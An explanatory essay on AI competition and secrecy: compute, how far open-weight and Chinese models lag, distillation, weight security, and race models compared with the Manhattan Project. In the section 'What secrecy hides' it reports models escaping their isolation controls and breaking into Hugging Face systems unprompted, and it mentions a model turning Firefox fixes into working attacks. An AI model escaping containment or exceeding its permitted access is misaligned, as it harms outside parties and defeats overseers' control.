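Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, because it is expensive and a spy cannot pass it on in a document. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips. The Allies similarly tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union.

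But a state with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb, while a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power can still train a somewhat worse model. Chips are also easier to get than plutonium, since companies can rent them through the cloud or smuggle them, and training a model doesn't use them up.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability also falls quickly, as if the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb shrank every year. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the o1 figure is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models from a year earlier or less.

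Perhaps the most important difference is that the Manhattan Project spent far more on making fissile material than on science, while AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for the final training of the models they release. A stolen result could therefore save a rival some computing power by showing it which experiments to skip. The saving seems limited so far, since MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

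Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference. This seems right, but a tenfold disadvantage has put companies only months behind.

### How far behind are they?

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives a simple way to measure a lag in months. Take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests, then look for the earliest closed model that did at least as well:

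lag = (release date of the open-weight model) − (release date of the earliest closed model with at least the same score)

The answer depends heavily on the tests. These are the lags for a single model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026:

| Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results, quoted by CAISI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and its successor | At most 2 months |
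| A general index, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall ability, by CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Developers have an interest in choosing tests that suit their models, and they can tune a model to public tests. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

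Private tests can have the opposite bias and underestimate open-weight models. Testers often use an outside company to host the model, and the hosted version may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

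A gap in scores is harder to interpret than a gap in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at around 3%, the lowest on record. But when a test is easy for both models, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 93% on a set of difficult science questions. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%.

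Averages over many models give similar lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by between four and 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. The two comparisons overlap a good deal because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

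It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average for open-weight models was three months in October 2025, so by that measure the gap has grown slightly. In cybersecurity, AISI found that it shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months, using a newer Z.ai model and different tests. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Most of these changes are smaller than the differences between tests of the same model, so it would be unwise to infer a trend from them.

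All these measurements start from the day a company releases a model. Companies also have unreleased models, so the measurements understate how far rivals are behind the best existing models.

### Ord's estimate

Ord used the case of the atomic spies to suggest that even if an AI project were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would reach rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He doesn't show how he arrived at this range, but it fits the Soviet case fairly well. Cairncross sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report about two months after the British finished it, and the Soviets learned about plutonium about two years after the Americans first isolated it. The plutonium delay was nearly three years if counted from May 1940, when the Americans worked out on paper that plutonium would make a bomb.

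Nearly all the measured AI lags fall within Ord's range, but this only weakly supports it. The top of the range is 12 times the bottom, so the lags could easily fall within it even if his estimate were wrong. The measurements also cover a different period. Ord counts from a breakthrough to when a rival learns of it, while the lags run from one model's release to another's. A company may make a breakthrough long before it releases anything, and a rival that learns of the breakthrough then has to train a model, which alone might take three months. The rival may also have had the idea independently, in which case the lag doesn't reflect a leak.

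Single results make a better test. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Other companies needed only months to follow o1. These cases suggest that ideas spread at a rate towards the lower end of Ord's range. However, people remember these cases because the copying was quick, and outsiders can't count the ideas that only one company has discovered.

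Ord inferred that rivals would be only just behind the leader, so the leader would have almost no time for safety work at the end. This doesn't follow for the bomb, because the Soviets still needed plutonium once they had the design. It is more plausible for AI, where turning an idea into a product requires much less.

### Legal ways to catch up

A short lag is not evidence of theft, because rivals can also learn by reading published research, working out a method from what a new model does, or hiring people who know it.

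Hiring brings in ideas, engineering practice and judgement together, but people move in both directions. Epoch AI notes that researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, and that the richest companies often poach researchers from others. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help the leaders at least as much as the followers.

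### Distillation

A company can also train its model on the answers of a better one, without obtaining that model's weights or its developer's documents. People in the field loosely call this distillation. It is hard to classify as either espionage or open assistance, because the developer willingly sells the answers but forbids customers to train competing models on them.

Epoch AI thinks distillation probably helps followers more than copying research ideas does, and guesses that it could cut the computing power they need severalfold, though not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) scored 73% on a mathematics test, compared with 80% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 29%. Distillation alone also can't take a follower past the leader, and it stops working if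 the leader keeps its best model private.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, most of them by MiniMax. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That would be plenty to improve a model, since about four billion are enough to distil R1. But the accusation rests on Anthropic's own customer records, which outsiders can't examine, and the exchanges alone don't show how much the Chinese models improved.

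DeepSeek had already answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. Its researchers wrote in their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that they had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the late stage of their base model's training. They accepted that some could have got in by accident, because the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning. These denials are fairly specific, but outsiders would need the training data to check them.

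The accusers also have a commercial interest. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want their government to regulate distillation by Chinese companies, which sell competing models at lower prices. That interest is a reason to want better evidence, though it doesn't make the accusations false.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may show what distillation can and can't do. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would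 make sense because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would see few good examples. However, K3 would probably have had the same results if Moonshot had simply put less effort into cybersecurity.

### A case of theft

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that makes large numbers of them work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, he had started an AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology.

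Ding took engineering knowledge rather than model weights, so his case is closer to the theft of plant designs from Oak Ridge than to the theft of a finished product. It also fits a prediction in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* that money would motivate AI spies more than it did atomic spies, because private companies do most AI work.

The case is good evidence that such thefts happen, but not that they help rivals. The jury had to decide whether Ding stole secrets and intended to benefit China, not whether any Chinese company built something sooner as a result. The documents he took would also have been much less useful to anyone without many chips.

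### How well companies guard their models

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The lowest would stop amateurs, and the highest would withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states. They concluded that no company could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

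Companies have improved their security since then, but they have set limited goals. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other thieves, but did not claim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders such as Fuchs, who worked for a capable state.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had tightened security around their most capable models. They understandably gave no details, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies could now stop a state from stealing the models. A lack of known thefts wouldn't settle the question either, because American officials in 1944 hadn't detected the spies at Los Alamos.

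### When two laboratories find the same thing

Anthropic and OpenAI made that announcement because of a discovery they wanted to keep secret. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there to find. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They say the public is in no immediate danger.

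Anthropic had been more open that July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm.

The December statement does not specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, any company with a capable enough model would probably find them fairly readily, much as several physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week in 1939. The evidence for this would be weaker because the two companies read the same research and compete for the same staff, but a third company would probably have read that research too.

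Secrecy therefore can't keep such a discovery from everybody for long, but it can delay its spread. Groves wanted the same delay from secrecy about the bomb. Delay is more useful here because organisations can use the time to switch to newer encryption standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Once an organisation has switched, the discovery can do it much less harm, although an attacker who has stored its old messages may still be able to read them.

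Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, the companies may have just enough time, especially since outsiders cannot yet use the models that found the weaknesses. Organisations that take several years to switch probably won't have enough time. These are rough guesses, because a rival might be further ahead in mathematics than in general ability, and even a capable model has to search in the right place to find a weakness.

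The announcement makes it easier for rivals to know where to look, because they now know that widely used cryptography has weaknesses that AI can find, and that these are not in the post-quantum standards. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, since they had to give people a reason to switch. The details of a repair can also help others find the weakness it fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

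The companies' decision to stay silent also applies only to them. Szilard's plan to withhold fission research collapsed in 1939 when a single laboratory refused to join, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that there are AI laboratories outside the United States. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their models won't help customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but these safeguards won't affect an open-weight model that becomes good enough to find weaknesses in that cryptography by itself.

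## Arguments for and against secrecy in AI development

The leading AI companies are only months ahead of their rivals, and people disagree about whether companies and governments should protect that lead by keeping more of the work secret. Supporters of secrecy point to the Soviet spies who helped end the American atomic monopoly early, while opponents point to the American race against a German bomb project that hardly existed.

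### The case for a protected lead

The main argument for secrecy is that it could make AI development safer. A developer with a comfortable lead can use some of it for testing, whereas one with a rival close behind may have to cut corners to stay ahead. Theft narrows the lead, so better security should make the leader more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this reasoning.

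In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works properly; otherwise the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

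If all the teams know each other's ability, the leader can take only so much care before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The limit, which can't exceed 1, is:

leader's safety = lead in ability ÷ enmity

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and the enmity 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.8. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, leaving it about a 40% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the runner-up, because it offers an 80% chance of a result the runner-up values at 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would do better by overtaking.

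| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

In the model, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%, or to 87.5% if it also makes the teams more hostile. These inputs are invented, and the model doesn't measure a lead in months, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a real theft.

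*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* uses this model to argue that people worried about AI safety should oppose espionage, whichever side it helps. Spying narrows the lead, increases enmity and reveals rivals' abilities to each other. Armstrong and colleagues found that more of this information usually raises the risk.

The point about information seems weak. In the model, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own. With two teams, maximum enmity and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is then 50%. It is 67% if each team knows only its own ability, and still 67% if both teams know both abilities. Learning a rival's ability through spying therefore makes no difference in this example, and it can reduce the risk in some cases with low enmity.

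A bigger problem is that a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. *AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, says the winner of the current race is unlikely to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since it carried on at full speed after its leaders learned how far behind Germany was. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign because there was no German bomb to deter. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so it had another reason to hurry. A company in peacetime might be more willing to slow down, though it would have investors to satisfy.

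### When a close race is safer

A bigger lead doesn't always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. At each stage, a state can deploy the technology as it is or wait until it understands it better. The danger comes when a state is behind but still has a chance of winning.

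An invented example shows why a state that is behind might take more risk than one that has caught up. Suppose that a disaster does each state 1 unit of harm, losing the race does 0.8 and winning does none. If the state that is behind waits, it will lose and suffer 0.8. If it deploys the AI it has, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. Its average harm is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is less than 0.8, so it deploys. If it caught up, it would understand the technology better and could compete without taking such a large risk.

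The result changes if the states are less hostile. If the harm from losing is only 0.1, the expected harm is 0.1 from waiting and 0.15 from gambling, so the state waits. It also waits if the harm from losing is still 0.8 but it is so far behind that it has only a 1% chance of winning, because the expected harm is then about 0.81 from gambling and 0.8 from waiting. In these two cases, helping the state to catch up would make the race more dangerous, which is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model.

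So theft could in principle make a race safer, if the thief is both capable and desperate. Chinese AI companies are certainly capable, but it is less clear that anyone in China is desperate enough, because they would have to think that losing was nearly as bad as a disaster that also hurt them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* accepts that theft could make a race safer but argues that the extra enmity caused by spying outweighs this benefit. In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer. But secrecy can also increase enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make trust harder to build.

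There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants compete in pairs. Each round, participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback at the end for anyone who won or tied. Participants who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead less often.

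This would support both the hope that the leader in a race will be careful and the fear that those behind will be reckless. But the experimenters looked for this pattern only after their results had supported neither of their planned hypotheses, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The setbacks in the experiment also harmed only the participant who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too. A more robust finding was that participants often chose unsafe development just after their opponent had. Participants could see what their opponent had done, but rivals developing AI in secret would have to guess at each other's choices, and might assume the worst.

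### Safety work that can't wait

Ord expects key ideas to leak even from a very secure laboratory, so he concludes that a developer has to do the safety work while it builds powerful AI, and can't plan to use its lead to make the AI safe afterwards.

This advice seems good even if his estimate of the leaks is wrong, since a developer that keeps its lead would still benefit from having started early. The best objection is that some safety work has to come late, because researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, and the worst problems may appear only in the most capable models. Starting early reduces the time needed at the end, but probably not to zero, so a lead would still help.

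*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying matters more if AI progress depends on a few key ideas than if it depends on scale. This is a problem for supporters of secrecy, because ideas are also the hardest thing to protect. Employees take them to new jobs, and other people may think of them independently. If scale matters most, hiding research achieves less, and the leading developer should mainly guard its chips and model weights.

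The essay also suggests that controls on information and on materials can reinforce each other. Stolen knowledge of plutonium may have weakened Allied control of uranium, and a stolen training method that needed less computing power would similarly weaken American controls on chip exports. This is a reason to keep some research secret even if chips matter more than ideas.

### What secrecy hides

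In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His calculations were flawed, but some physicists stayed worried until the first test in 1945. The test did not ignite the atmosphere, but only people inside the secret project could check the physicists' work, and nobody else had a say in whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

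*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that secrecy may be partly why the United States built a large arsenal of hydrogen bombs in the early Cold War without seriously studying how catastrophic a war with them would be. It argues that the problem is likely to be worse with AI, because even the developers don't understand very well how their models work. If researchers need to study the inside of a model to find out whether it is safe, secrecy reduces the number of people who can do this.

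This applies especially to models that a company uses only internally. Customers and independent researchers can test a released model, but they rely on the company to tell them about an unreleased one. A model used only internally can still affect outsiders. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI describes testing its models' hacking abilities after reducing their safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI could hardly have kept this secret once another company was involved, but it would have been much easier to keep quiet about a failure that affected only its own computers.

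Outside evaluators can look at unreleased models, but companies control what the evaluators see. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes how the evaluation group METR, where she works, prepared a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, with the participation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to plan its argument in advance and ask questions that were obviously relevant to the risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all of the information. When other people saw the material, they raised many points that the group hadn't considered.

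METR would benefit from more access, but the restrictions Cotra describes are specific. They resemble the Manhattan Project's compartmentalisation, which also worked badly when people didn't know which facts they would need.

The best reply is that a company can hide its work from rivals without hiding it from everybody. A government office or an evaluator with security clearance could check for dangers and keep the details secret. This would solve part of the problem, though a few cleared people will miss things a whole field would notice. They would also have to trust officials to lift the restrictions when the reasons for them have gone, and Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy gives little reason to expect that.

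### The German bomb and the missile gap

Secrecy can also make rivals look more dangerous than they are. The Americans feared a German bomb for years after the German army had given up on one. In the late 1950s, they overestimated the Soviet missile threat.

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957. That November an official study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap", and American intelligence came to expect several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. He and a colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

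In both cases, clever and well-meaning people thought they were losing a race with a ruthless enemy, so they sped up work on a dangerous weapon. The obvious lesson for AI is to find out whether a rival is really racing before starting a crash programme. Finding out early is especially important because a large project is hard to stop, and the United States went on building missiles even after 1961.

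Both mistakes began with the rival's secrecy. In the missile case, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also bluffed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American secrecy then helped the mistakes persist. Officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, so most people who believed in the gap could not learn that it was false. According to Ellsberg, Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons for leaving Los Alamos because officials had threatened to deport him.

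But these cases are also an argument for spying. The Alsos mission showed that Germany had no bomb, and American satellites helped to show that the Soviet Union had few missiles. The Americans lacked information about their rivals, and publishing their own research would not have given them that.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies this problem with another formal model. A state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Correcting the mistake reduces competition if the states learn they are far apart, but if they learn they are close, they cut back on safety to win. Overall, openness about capabilities is better in the model, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. However, many people who want to race for AI expect a small lead to be decisive.

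The two scares are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having been false. After 1945 the Soviet Union really was racing to build a bomb, and the Americans underestimated it. A false belief that a rival is ahead would be hard to sustain about released AI models, because anybody can test them. It is easier to be wrong about a rival's unreleased models or its government's intentions.

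### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. This was its top recommendation, according to MeriTalk. Gibbons (2026) adds in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

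The American government has compared its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the programme is far more open than Los Alamos was. In July 2026 the Department of Energy publicly announced the first 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications and involving 142 universities and 157 companies, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Politicians who invoke the Manhattan Project may therefore want its funding and urgency without its secrecy.

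Others want the state to take over AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't control it. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution leads to calls for political control. Even if so, that doesn't show that political control of AI would be wrong. Most people are glad that nuclear weapons, for example, are kept out of private hands.

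Whether a state project would make AI safer seems to depend on its aim. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of companies racing to build AGI, developed by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, adding companies makes the race riskier, and a public project could help if it put safety ahead of speed. The commission wanted a project that would put speed ahead of safety. The model also shows that a company that convincingly commits to caution can persuade its rivals to slow down. Secrecy makes this difficult, because rivals have to see that the commitment is real.

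A secret AI project would also face problems that Groves did not have. His was a state project that did not need to sell anything. AI companies earn money by releasing their models, and Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful capability to the public. The heads of a few private companies make these release decisions, whereas the President decided whether to use the bomb. Groves could also rely on wartime censorship and a workforce with strong patriotic reasons to keep quiet. In peacetime, AI researchers can publish, talk to journalists or move to a competitor, within the limits of their contracts.

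A government could remove some of these differences by banning the sale of the best models and restricting what researchers may publish and where they may work. But the companies would lose much of the income that pays for their research, and the restrictions might drive away the people the project needs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also warns that if only the careful projects use background checks, the people they reject may go to work for less careful ones.

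According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND has proposed that the United States keep its options open for now, partly by investing in ways to monitor AI development at home and abroad and to verify agreements. Such monitoring and verification would be useful under most policies and would make another missile gap less likely.

### Guarding weights and sharing research

Positions between full secrecy and full openness try to separate information that is dangerous to share from information that is dangerous to hide. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes some helpful conditions from Wellerstein, who thinks secrecy may be justified for information that others are unlikely to discover independently, that could do much more harm than good, and that people can control.

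Model weights come closest to meeting these conditions. A rival can train an equally good model, but it won't independently arrive at the same weights. General research ideas often fail to meet the conditions because other researchers can rediscover them. Evidence that a model is dangerous is usually worth sharing because it helps other developers avoid the same problem, although instructions for misusing the model may not be.

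*AI 2040* describes a nearly complete division between public research and secret weights. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to publish all AI research and to delay AI that is smarter than humans in every way until 2040. Cotra explains that almost anyone could see the training code and run experiments, but the weights would stay secret, even from the researchers using them. Outsiders, including experts at competing companies, could then check whether a developer was following the rules.

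Cotra admits this is a lot to ask. Companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The published research would also help anyone running a secret project in breach of the deal, so the plan depends on detecting such projects. She expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits, and hopes more evaluators will work inside the companies. OpenAI also supports independent assessments and common transparency rules, along with stricter security requirements.

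Countries could also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal can hold without an outside enforcer, but if the rewards of winning are high, it works only when the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain ranges. The nuclear version of this bargain has a mixed record. India's first nuclear test, for example, used help that Canada and the United States had given for peaceful purposes.

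Sharing only safety findings seems less controversial, since it gives away less of the leader's advantage. But somebody still has to decide which findings are safe to publish, which is harder when several laboratories can each decide alone. If five laboratories have the same dangerous result and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish it. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives laboratories a reason to consult each other before publishing, much as Szilard wanted physicists to do in 1939.

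Better safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if states are holding back from the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version safer may tempt them to use it, which can cancel the benefit or raise the overall risk. This is a reason to combine shared safety findings with limits on what developers may deploy. It is only a weak reason to keep the findings secret, because a developer that is going to deploy a powerful model anyway should know how to make it safer.
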